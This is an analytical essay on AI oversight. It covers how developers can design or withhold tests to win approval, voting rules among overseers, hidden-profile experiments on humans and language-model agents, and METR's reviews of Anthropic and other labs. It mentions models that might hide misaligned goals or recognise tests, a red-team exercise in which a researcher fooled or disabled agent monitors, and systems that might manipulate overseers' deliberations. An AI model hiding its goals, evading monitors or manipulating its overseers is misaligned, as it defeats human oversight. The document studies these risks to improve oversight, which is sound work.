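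If the evaluator knows that every developer ran the second test, it treats silence as a fail and refuses approval. Suppose instead that only 30% ran the test. Of the 398 developers that stay silent, 350 never ran it and 48 are hiding a fail. The average risk in this group is 23.6%, which is within the evaluator's limit, so it approves them all, including 24 with dangerous systems that had failed the test. The evaluator would refuse the silent developers only if it believed that more than about 38% of all developers had run the test, and it would then also refuse many that had hidden nothing.

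A legitimate reason for secrecy has the same effect. Suppose every developer has a second result, but some cannot publish theirs because the details would help attackers. A developer whose second result is a fail can claim the same reason. Once about 62% of developers have a real security reason, a moderate evaluator that knows this share will approve every developer that withholds its second result.

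One remedy is to ask directly whether other results exist. A developer with an undisclosed failed result then has to disclose it, lie or visibly refuse to answer. US congressman Greg Casar tried this after Anthropic disclosed three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered which models, evaluation types and period its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm there were no other incidents. Even such a large number of runs is hard to interpret without knowing what the company left out of the search.

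Another remedy is to let a trusted outsider read the confidential material. The applicant can no longer use security as an excuse to withhold text from that reader, who can tell everyone else whether the withheld text matters to the decision.

### What a summary can hide

A summary does no harm if it keeps apart the cases that an overseer would decide differently. Suppose the developer reports only that a system passed most of its three tests. This description covers 260 systems with three passes and 240 with two, and their average risk is 10.4%. A moderate overseer would approve both groups, so the summary doesn't change its decision. A strict overseer would approve the first 260 if it saw the full results, but with only the summary it has to refuse all 500. A developer whose system passed all three tests can therefore lose approval by summarising the results.

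METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of an inaccurate summary. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five had at first answered differently, and when Anthropic followed up with them, one never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic counted that person as a no because it concluded that they were clearly answering a different question. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

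The survey lost information before anyone summarised it, because its most reassuring answer was that the chance was below 50%. An employee who thought it was 1% and another who thought it was 49% would have ticked the same box, so an overseer worried about a 25% chance learns little from 15 such answers. METR saw the survey questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not fully judge whether Anthropic had pressured the five to change their minds, though it had no reason to think so.

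"Threshold not met" is also a summary, and its meaning depends on the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed its trigger for novel weapons in its August 2026 Risk Report, from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company reported that its models may provide significant uplift to threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but an overseer who read only the verdict would not know that it might have been different under the old wording.

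### An applicant who designs the test

In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), an applicant can conceal nothing and still get dangerous systems approved. The applicant chooses a test, tells the overseer exactly how the test works, and reports the result whatever it is. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) describes the sequence in general terms. The sender (here, the applicant) commits to a publicly known scheme, observes the truth and then sends whatever signal the scheme prescribes. The receiver (the overseer) updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. The commitment is a strong assumption, but a sender that cares about its reputation may have reason to keep to its scheme.

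Suppose an overseer in the worked example has no evidence except the developer's test. Half of all systems are dangerous, and the developer wants as many approvals as possible. It should design the test so that every safe system passes, because each safe system lowers the average risk among those that pass. It can then let dangerous systems pass until the average reaches the overseer's limit. Let x be the share of dangerous systems that pass. The risk after a pass is

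P(dangerous | pass) = 0.5x ÷ (0.5x + 0.5) = x ÷ (1 + x).

For a moderate overseer, x ÷ (1 + x) can be at most 1/4, so the largest possible x is 1/3. For a strict overseer, the limit is 1/10, so the largest possible x is 1/9. Out of 1,000 applications, the developer gets 667 past the moderate overseer, including 167 dangerous systems, and 556 past the strict one, including 56 dangerous systems. No other test would get more applications approved. With the moderate overseer, for example, at least three-quarters of the approved systems must be safe, and only 500 of the 1,000 are safe, so at most 667 can be approved.

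A moderate overseer gains nothing from this test, even though the test is informative and its results are reported honestly. The overseer counts each dangerous approval three times, as before, so its loss is 3 × 167, or about 500, the same as if it refused every application. The example's ordinary test is cruder but better by the overseer's own standards. It lets through 100 dangerous systems and blocks 100 safe ones, for a loss of 400.

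In practice, such a test might be a short search for dangerous behaviour. Anything the testers find is real, so only dangerous systems fail, but the testers miss some dangerous systems because they stop early. If the developer decides when they stop, it also decides how many dangerous systems pass. An overseer should therefore pay as much attention to who set the test's length and difficulty as to its result.

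### Tests the overseer has never heard of

Few developers can tune a test exactly as they would like. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study a developer that has only certain tests available and can hide some of them from the overseer. The overseer can check how any disclosed test works, but it can't order one it doesn't know about. If the overseer knew which tests the developer had, it could threaten the worst available outcome, such as refusal, unless the developer revealed them all. Gan and Li call this "shoot-the-agent". If the overseer doesn't know, the threat would also punish developers that have nothing more to reveal.

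Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, half of them safe. Every developer has a test that all safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones pass, and a few developers also have a perfect test. The ordinary test would get 600 systems approved and the perfect one only 500, so nobody volunteers the perfect test. The overseer can remove this incentive by committing in advance to approve only five out of six systems that pass the ordinary test, so that either test produces 500 approvals. For a moderate overseer, the lost approvals are worth it if more than 10% of developers have the perfect test.

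Rejecting some passes at random would be hard to defend, but a narrower release for systems with weaker tests would have a similar effect. Gan and Li find that the best rule often gives applicants the same reward over a range of tests, so revealing a better test never leaves them worse off. Their result assumes that a better-equipped applicant has every test a worse-equipped one has, plus others.

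### The threat of a second test

An overseer that can check the developer's work gets better evidence from the developer. Suppose a moderate overseer can run the usual 80% accurate test after it sees the developer's result. If a pass on the developer's test leaves a 25% risk, a fail on the overseer's own test raises it to 57%, and the overseer refuses.

The developer does best by making its own test so reliable that the overseer would approve even after a fail. A fail multiplies the odds of danger by four, so the odds before the fail, x, must satisfy 4x = 1/3, which gives x = 1/12. The number of dangerous systems approved falls from 167 to 42, and no safe ones are lost. The overseer's loss falls from 500 to 125. The developer still gets 542 approvals, more than any less informative test would give it.

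Once a system has passed the developer's test, the result of the overseer's own test does not change the decision. The overseer's test is still valuable because the developer expects the overseer to use it. It can also make up for a higher tolerance of risk. A moderate overseer that can test lets through 42 dangerous systems, compared with 56 for a strict overseer that cannot.

### Persuading several overseers at once

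If all the overseers see the same evidence and every one of them must consent, the developer has to design its test to satisfy the strictest one. For example, a panel of two moderate overseers and one strict one, none of which can investigate on its own, approves one-ninth of dangerous systems under unanimity but one-third under a two-out-of-three rule, because the two moderate votes are then enough.

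Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara reached a similar conclusion in 2016 when they studied how a politician might persuade voters. According to *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025), they found that unanimity is the best rule when voters' preferences are sufficiently aligned, because it requires the politician to provide the most information. The false alarms that counted against unanimity in the earlier voting examples cannot arise here, because nobody has a private test.

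A majority rule is especially weak when overseers worry about different things, because the applicant can win over a different majority each time. The following example adapts one from Castiglioni and colleagues about three voters and two candidates. Suppose an AI system is safe in just one of three areas, say biology, cybersecurity and finance, with each equally likely to be the safe one. Each of three overseers cares about a different area and approves if the chance that the system is safe there is at least 37.5%.

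With no further information, each of the three overseers puts the chance that their own area is safe at 33%, and all three refuse. With full information, only the overseer for the safe area approves, so the system fails to win a majority. But if the developer truthfully names one of the two unsafe areas, chosen at random, the chance that each of the other two is safe rises to 50%, and their overseers approve. The developer can therefore win a majority every time by telling only part of the truth. This doesn't work under unanimity, because the overseer for the named area refuses.

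### Rubber stamps and persuasion in sequence

The applicant has more ways to influence the decision if it can show different evidence to different overseers. Arjada Bardhi and Yingni Guo (2018) analysed this for a project that needs a group's unanimous consent. In one version of their model, the evidence shown to each member depends only on how good the project is for that member. The applicant then does best by giving high-quality information to the most demanding members and partial information to those in the middle. The most lenient members approve whatever they see.

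If the members' interests overlap, the demanding members' approval is good news for the lenient members too, so they can reasonably rely on it. But the applicant has arranged for only some of the signatures to reflect any checking. A lenient board committee could easily end up signing without checking, while the best evidence goes to a strict government institute. Akkar notes that the case for unanimity is also weaker here. Members with similar preferences prefer unanimity when the applicant has to show everyone the same evidence, but not necessarily when the applicant can inform them separately.

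The order in which an applicant approaches overseers also matters. Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole (2007) studied how the sponsor of a proposal gives information selectively to key members of a group and relies on them to sway the others, which they called a persuasion cascade. Suppose the developer shows a moderate evaluator one passed test, which leaves a 20% risk. The evaluator approves, and a moderate board committee that knows the evaluator's standard can approve without reading anything. A strict institute with a 10% limit would not follow them. If the developer first persuades the institute with evidence that meets its limit, both moderate overseers can safely follow.

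### Leaving the decision to the most demanding overseer

Akkar asks which voting rule is best when overseers can receive evidence from an applicant and investigate for themselves. In his model, a lobbyist who always wants a policy enacted designs a public test at no cost. Each committee member can then investigate privately, at a cost, before they all vote at once. The members agree that a good policy should pass and a bad one should not, but they differ in how sure they need to be that a policy is good before they support it.

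He proves that no voting rule does better than letting the most demanding member decide alone. Under that rule, the committee never blocks a good policy, enacts as few bad ones as possible, and never has to investigate. The reasoning is similar to that behind the second test. The lobbyist provides just enough evidence to stop the most demanding member from investigating, since any doubt he leaves might lead to a refusal. The same evidence would satisfy every other member too, so under any other rule the lobbyist could run the same test and win at least as often. He would switch tests only to get more bad policies through.

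The most demanding member is the one who needs the most certainty to approve without further investigation, and this isn't always the one with the lowest tolerance for risk. In the worked example, a moderate overseer with a free test must be about 92% sure that a system is safe before it would approve regardless of the result, while a strict overseer that cannot test needs to be only 90% sure. The decision should therefore go to the overseer that can test. Current arrangements fit poorly with this, because the outside evaluators with the best access in late 2026 have no vote.

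The assumption that fits AI review least well is probably that the applicant can design any test it likes. Nobody knows how to build a test that every safe system passes and that catches exactly the intended share of dangerous ones, and some models may detect that they are being tested. Akkar shows that his result can fail if the choice of tests is limited. In his counter-example, one member must be 80% sure that a policy is good and the other 60%, and the lobbyist has only two tests. If the demanding member decides, the lobbyist uses a test that passes 80% of good policies and 20% of bad ones. If the lenient member decides, the lobbyist uses a test that passes every good policy and two-thirds of the bad ones.

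Neither arrangement is better on every count, but the lenient member does better by handing over the decision. It treats enacting a bad policy as one and a half times as bad as blocking a good one. With 500 policies of each kind, its loss is 500 if it decides and 250 if the demanding member does. The theorem's practical lesson therefore holds in this example, even though its proof does not.

Other assumptions are more of a problem. The members begin with the same information, but a government institute may hold classified evidence that another decider would never see. The members also agree on which policies are good, and the lobbyist publishes whatever his test finds. Akkar assumes the equilibrium most favourable to the lobbyist, and acknowledges there may be others in which members keep investigating. He also has no reason to consider bribery or political pressure, which are easier to apply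 to one decider than to three. His result is a good argument for giving the most demanding overseer a veto, but a weaker argument for removing the other overseers' vetoes.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the fullest public record of an outsider checking a developer's evidence. In the 2025 pilot, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage human work in ways that lead to catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on how autonomously Opus 4 could act.

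METR also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny an "assurance checklist" of assumptions. Two of them were that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and that no important information about its capabilities was missing. The second is the direct question that Dye's argument calls for, because a company that has answered it can no longer innocently withhold information.

METR's questions also led to new evidence, which an overseer that only collects existing documents would have missed. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It may not have known this when it made its first statement.

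METR could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, but interviewed only one before publishing. That person's account contained no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a small sample.

METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low but disagreed with some of the argument for that conclusion, in particular because Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. Before publication, Anthropic dealt with many of METR's criticisms, and the number of significant issues fell from six to three.

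A review of Claude Opus 4.6 followed in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records more than two dozen questions to Anthropic. Some answers were more reassuring than others. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an automated check for tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of training tasks, although staff had done a basic manual review to check that those tasks looked no more worrying than the rest. It also disclosed that one of its experiments on hidden sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments.

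METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR also said it was more confident overall because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In its review of automated research, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use, and without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information. An overseer that has to decide before release has no record of public use, so it might reasonably refuse approval on the same submission, even though the conclusion that the risk was very low later looked right.

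### How reviewers handled the redactions

Anthropic (2025) redacted its pilot report to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR and the internal review team could read all of the redacted text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR checked how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any missing passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the 2025 redactions reasonable and clearly marked. It also persuaded Anthropic to say more about how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in capabilities between models.

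The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. The fifth was labelled "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. These corrections are minor, but a reader of the public version could not have made them.

METR reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's report but did not assess whether the report should have included the facts that Anthropic shared only in private correspondence. A reviewer's approval of the redactions therefore does not guarantee that the report contains every important fact.

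Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. In 2025 it reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. For both 2026 reviews it could veto publication, though METR wanted to replace the veto with a right to redact. METR softened one minor point about training so that it would reveal less. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the sabotage report, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

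### Four companies and a silent exit

METR tried a less restrictive arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. None of the companies had the right to approve the final report. The table compares this exercise with the three reviews of Anthropic.

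| Subject | Period | Company's control over what METR published | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Review for confidential information | Risk is low |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | Redaction and veto | Risk is very low but not negligible |
| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 March to 8 May 2026 | Redaction and veto | Risk is very low, but the company's evidence does not establish it |
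| AI agents inside four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 (assessment window) | Redaction of its own private information, or withdrawal beforehand | Agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but not highly robust ones |

A company could leave the four-company exercise at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. This weakens unravelling, because readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. If exits were public, people would wonder what METR had found, which would give companies a reason to stay.

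METR is open about other compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with those companies. That is understandable for an evaluator that cannot demand access, but developers still influence the findings, even without a veto.

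Longer access can reveal things that documents do not. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes made while planning the attacks, so METR concluded that current models would find such attacks very hard to carry out. Someone who had read only a description of the monitors could not have established either point. Even Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will leave time for few such experiments.

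According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admitted in its report that these monitors do not cover all use of its agents and that there are simple ways to disable them. The company described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is a good reason for secrecy, since a future model could learn from the details, but without them the public cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

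An outside reviewer could judge that. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an external review of the report, but thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not done so and recommends that it do so next time. The Next Web reports that the public version also redacts an incident.

An article carried by Webull reports that Anthropic's updated scaling policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports and allows it to divide the unredacted review among several outside reviewers. Dividing the work lets specialists judge the parts they understand best. But if one reviewer reads that the monitors catch most misbehaviour and another reads how to switch those monitors off, each may approve its own part, and neither will notice the problem unless they can talk to each other.

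## How overseers share evidence, and why they often fail to

If the three overseers in the worked example shared their test results with one another, most of the problems with voting would disappear. Overseers with the same limit on risk would all vote the same way, so it would not matter whether the rule required two votes or three. But an overseer may be unable or unwilling to share its evidence, and even overseers who talk freely tend to leave out facts that only one of them knows.

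### Agreeing without pooling the evidence

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, use Bayes' rule to form estimates from private evidence, and have common knowledge of both estimates, then the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two such people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates, with each revising after hearing the other. They will agree after a finite number of turns, as long as each could have had only finitely many different pieces of evidence.

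In the worked example, the board committee and the evaluator can share their evidence by announcing their risk estimates, without showing each other any documents. Suppose both have a pass. The committee announces a risk of 20%. The evaluator knows that the committee would announce 20% only if it had a pass, so it adds its own pass and announces 5.9%. The committee then reaches the same estimate.

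However, overseers can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose a model has learned one of two tricks for evading monitoring software, and the developer will install one of two monitors, each of which catches a different trick and misses the other. All four combinations are equally likely. The evaluator knows which trick the model has learned, and the committee knows which monitor the developer has chosen. Both put the risk that the model will evade the monitor at 50%, so they agree, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. Yet if the evaluator named the trick and the committee named the monitor, both would know for certain whether the deployment was safe.

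An exact tie like this is unusual. If one trick had a probability of 51%, the committee's estimate would be 49% with one monitor and 51% with the other, so announcing it would reveal which monitor it was, though no real overseer reports a risk that precisely.

Announcing decisions reveals even less than announcing estimates. A strict overseer says "refuse" whether the system passes or fails its test, so three strict overseers would learn nothing from one another and would refuse even a system that passed every test.

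An estimate also leaves out where it came from, so nobody can tell whether two matching estimates rest on separate tests or on the same one. Overseers therefore need to exchange their reasons as well as their numbers. (People who start from different probabilities may still disagree after that, which the next section takes up.)

### Hidden profiles

Overseers can exchange reasons by talking, but groups are surprisingly bad at this. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Going by other students' ratings, Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. When every member read everything, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person.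 Together the members still had all eight, and they had been told that their information might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

Psychologists call this design a hidden profile, because a group can identify the best option only by combining what each member alone knows. Discussion often made the original mistake worse. In one version, designed to tilt everyone towards Candidate B, 61% of the students preferred B before they talked and 75% afterwards. Seven of the 38 groups chose A, the best candidate, and all seven included at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

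Probability partly explains why overseers often fail to share facts that only one of them knows. If each of three overseers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a fact known to all three will come up about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), while a fact known to only one will come up 30% of the time. Stasser and Titus argue that people are also more likely to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

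In a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all knew everything, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The groups also mentioned more shared than unshared information, by about two standard deviations. Discussing the shared information seems to have helped little, since Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information its members discussed.

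Even sharing all the evidence may not be enough. *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt) describes an experiment in which participants studied their own partial information and then read the record of a discussion that covered every fact. They still hardly ever found the best option, apparently because they judged the new facts by whether they fitted the preference they had already formed. An overseer that has told the press which way it is leaning may well do the same, so it is safer for overseers to exchange evidence before any of them takes a position.

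Appointing someone to argue against the favoured option can also help. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger.

In most of these experiments, people had only a short discussion and little at stake. Professional overseers have weeks and written reports, so they probably do better. But the experimenters made sure that each group held all the facts it needed, and nobody can guarantee that for the overseers of an AI system.

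### Groups of language models

Reviewers now use AI agents to read and compare evidence, as the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face breach did. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested whether groups of such agents avoid the mistake human groups make. They built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and ran 15 language models on it. A single agent with all the information chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups of agents with the same information divided between them did so 30.1% of the time.

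In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge in an emergency. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two places look better. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river has almost reached the bridge to West City, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel.

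Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. Human groups with divided information were right 38.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for people who had all of it. GPT-4.1 agents were right 23.3% of the time on the same tasks. Larger groups of agents did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one point with seven.

To find out why the agents failed, the researchers changed the rules of discussion on 18 of the tasks.

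| Rules of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a doubt about the favourite, then sums up before voting | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent discloses everything at the start | 93% | 98% |

Unlike the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment, the agents could use the evidence once they saw it. They failed because they didn't share it with each other. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share all information raised their accuracy to only 47% on three tasks where a single agent given all the information scored 73%.

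The models in that study date from 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 95% of the time when it had all the information, and 43% when the information was divided among agents that took turns to speak. The researchers then added a controller, a program that tracks how confident the agents are, how much they disagree and whether the latest message added a new fact. It uses this to choose which agent speaks next and what to prompt it for, such as a challenge to the leading answer or a fact nobody has mentioned. Across 12 models, agents scored 83% on average with a controller that used simple fixed rules, compared with 26% when they took turns.

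That comparison may exaggerate the gain. The controllers' scores are all multiples of 1/45 and the turn-taking scores look like multiples of 1/195, so the two methods were probably tested on different sets of tasks. The pattern still agrees with HiddenBench. When Babu and colleagues removed the controller's instruction to call on agents who had said little, accuracy fell more than when they removed any other instruction. The person chairing a panel of overseers could likewise ask the quietest member what it knows that the others have not mentioned.

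### Reasons to stay silent

Overseers who want different outcomes may deliberately hide evidence from one another. Research on hidden profiles usually assumes that group members cooperate, but Toma and Vasiljevic (2012) question this assumption in *Motivated information processing in group decision making*. Matthew Jackson and Xu Tan (2013) studied experts who inform a vote and can conceal evidence but not fake it. What the experts disclose depends on their own preferences and on the voting rule, since the rule determines whom they have to convince.

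In the worked example, suppose the government institute is strict, the other two overseers are moderate, and an overseer can plausibly claim that its test is unfinished. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the institute may hide a pass. If the other two have announced one pass and one fail, they put the risk at about 50% and refuse. The institute's pass would lower their estimate to 20%, and they would approve over its objection. Under unanimity, the institute can safely reveal its pass because it can still refuse.

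But a unanimity rule gives a moderate overseer a reason to hide bad news. Suppose the evaluator and the institute have both announced passes, and the committee has a fail. Together, these results put the risk at 20%, which the committee would accept but the institute would not. The committee therefore claims to have no result. If the institute thinks the committee had only a 50% chance of having finished its tests, it estimates the risk at 8.6% and approves.

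Both overseers can withhold a result only if they can claim that the test is unfinished. A panel can prevent this by requiring each overseer to submit its result in a sealed file by a fixed date, before anyone knows the others' results, and then opening all the files together.

Theoretical results differ on whether requiring unanimity encourages honesty. Jackson and Tan found cases in which it brings out more evidence than majority rule. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen (2006), who unlike Jackson and Tan allowed committee members to lie, found that unanimity supports full honesty only if the members are certain to want the same thing. The results suggest that requiring unanimity is less of a problem when overseers can check one another's claims.

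Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv (2007) showed that when voters can talk before they vote, all rules that require more than one vote but not every vote can produce the same outcomes. If everybody votes for whatever the discussion favoured, changing one vote makes no difference, so nobody gains by voting differently.

Goeree and Yariv (2011) tested in the laboratory how discussion affects group decisions under a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity. The rules led to clearly different decisions when participants could not talk. Discussion reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule. Most participants revealed their private information truthfully, even when their interests differed. In the worked example, honest discussion would cut the errors that moderate overseers make under unanimity from 248 to 104 in 1,000 applications, the same number as under a two-out-of-three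 rule.

The honesty of participants in such an experiment is encouraging, but it may not carry over to companies and governments, because the participants have no employer to protect or confidentiality agreement to break.

### When the applicant talks to each overseer separately

A developer can also exploit overseers' failure to share evidence. Suppose none of the three moderate overseers has its own test. The developer can privately recommend a system to any of them, and they all know how it decides which overseers to send a recommendation to. It recommends every safe system to all three. As with the public test in the previous section, a moderate overseer can accept a recommendation as long as it receives one for no more than a third of dangerous systems.

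Under a two-out-of-three rule, the developer has to mislead only two overseers at a time. It can therefore get half of all dangerous systems approved by recommending each one to two overseers chosen at random. Each overseer then receives false recommendations for two-thirds of that half, or exactly one-third of all dangerous systems. The table shows the number of dangerous systems approved, out of 500.

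| Approvals needed | Overseers keep their messages to themselves | Overseers compare all messages |
|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 167 |
| Two | 250 | 167 |
| Three | 167 | 167 |

Private messages give the developer no advantage under unanimity, because it has to mislead every overseer at once. If two approvals are enough, the number falls from 250 to 167 when just two overseers show each other everything the developer told them.

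In larger panels, a little more communication can make matters worse. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, give an example in which a seller needs five of nine people to say yes to a product. Each person starts out believing there is a one-third chance that the product is good, and says yes if that chance reaches one-half. The seller succeeds 93% of the time if nobody talks, and 89% if eight of the nine compare the seller's messages in pairs. If all nine sit in a circle and compare messages with both neighbours, the seller succeeds 93% of the time again, even though there are more than twice as many conversations as with pairs. If everybody shares with everybody, the rate drops to 67%.

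Two people in a pair see the same messages and so make the same decision, which limits the seller's choice of whom to mislead. In the circle, nobody sees everything that somebody else sees, so the seller can again treat them all differently. With n people, k required approvals and a starting belief λ that the product is good, the seller's success rate is

λ × (n + k) ÷ k

without communication and 2λ with full communication, provided that the product is unpromising enough at the start. The two are equal when k = n, so the effect disappears under unanimity. The seller also has to know exactly who talks to whom.

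Kerman and colleagues assume that people take the messages they receive at face value. An overseer that considers when its own vote would decide the outcome would be harder to fool. In the three-overseer example, the developer recommends safe systems to everyone, so its two colleagues would split only when the system is dangerous. Since its vote would matter only for dangerous systems, it should refuse.

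A single leak can ruin a scheme of this kind if the applicant did not expect it. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2025) describes a seller with three buyers, one of them very sceptical. If the sceptic shows the others the discouraging message it received, the seller's expected profit on a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002, where 1 is the revenue from one sale. But a seller that expects a leak can keep about 0.22 by also sending some discouraging messages about good products, so that such a message no longer proves that the product is bad. Overseers should therefore not rely on occasional conversations to expose an applicant. They could require it to send every document and answer to all of them at once.

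### Evidence that overseers may not share

Trade secrets are the most common obstacle to a requirement to share evidence. In the US and the EU, a company can lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret, so developers make evaluators sign confidentiality agreements. An evaluator may then be free to tell a government institute its conclusion but not the finding behind it. Developers may also hesitate to give documents to a government because the public can request official records. US freedom of information law exempts trade secrets, but the developer has to rely on an agency to apply the exemption.

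A government institute can have the opposite problem. Suppose a system fails the institute's test because it correctly answers questions from classified weapons research. The institute can't say which answers were right without revealing secrets, so the board committee can't judge whether the result was a false alarm. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration partly got round this in 2025 when they developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. The agency supplied warning signs it was allowed to share, and they tested the filter on artificial prompts, which also protected the privacy of Anthropic's customers.

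Competition law can make it legally risky to share evidence when an overseer is a rival or business partner of the applicant, as Microsoft was on its joint safety board with OpenAI. Evidence of what a system can do and when it will be ready is commercially valuable, and competitors that exchange it may be accused of coordinating their launches. Findings about misbehaviour are easier to share. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results, although those models were already on sale. A panel can reduce the legal risk by keeping prices and launch dates out of its safety reports.

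### Keeping the discussion from the system

The system under review might also observe the overseers' discussion. Critch and Krueger suggest studying how a committee could keep its deliberations private from the system it oversees, so that the system has less reason and opportunity to manipulate them. But they add that a system may need some insight into a committee's reasoning to understand what its instructions are meant to achieve.

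If a committee asks the applicant's own model to summarise the evaluators' reports, members may not notice that the model influences which findings they see. If the committee publishes detailed minutes, it may also unknowingly teach the next model which tests the overseers trust. Using another developer's model for the summary avoids the first problem but puts confidential reports into a competitor's product.

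Critch and Krueger also propose research on helping committee members work through differences in what they believe. An AI assistant might help, but the HiddenBench experiments suggest that it should do more than summarise the discussion. GPT-4.1 groups improved far more when they had to offer new facts than when an agent summarised what they had already said.

### Sharing a conclusion without the data

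An overseer that cannot show its evidence to the others can show it to an intermediary they all trust. Suppose the three strict overseers give their results to a clerk, who announces only whether all three were passes. They then approve the same systems as if they had all seen every result. The clerk's answer still reveals some information, because an overseer with a pass that hears "no" learns that at least one other test was a fail. Its own estimate then rises from 20% to 40%.

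Trusted intermediaries already help oversee frontier AI systems. METR played this role in its four-company report, and Transluce will play it for OpenAI's board committee. Anyone who relies on an intermediary has to trust that it is competent, has no reason to please the applicant and has seen everything relevant.

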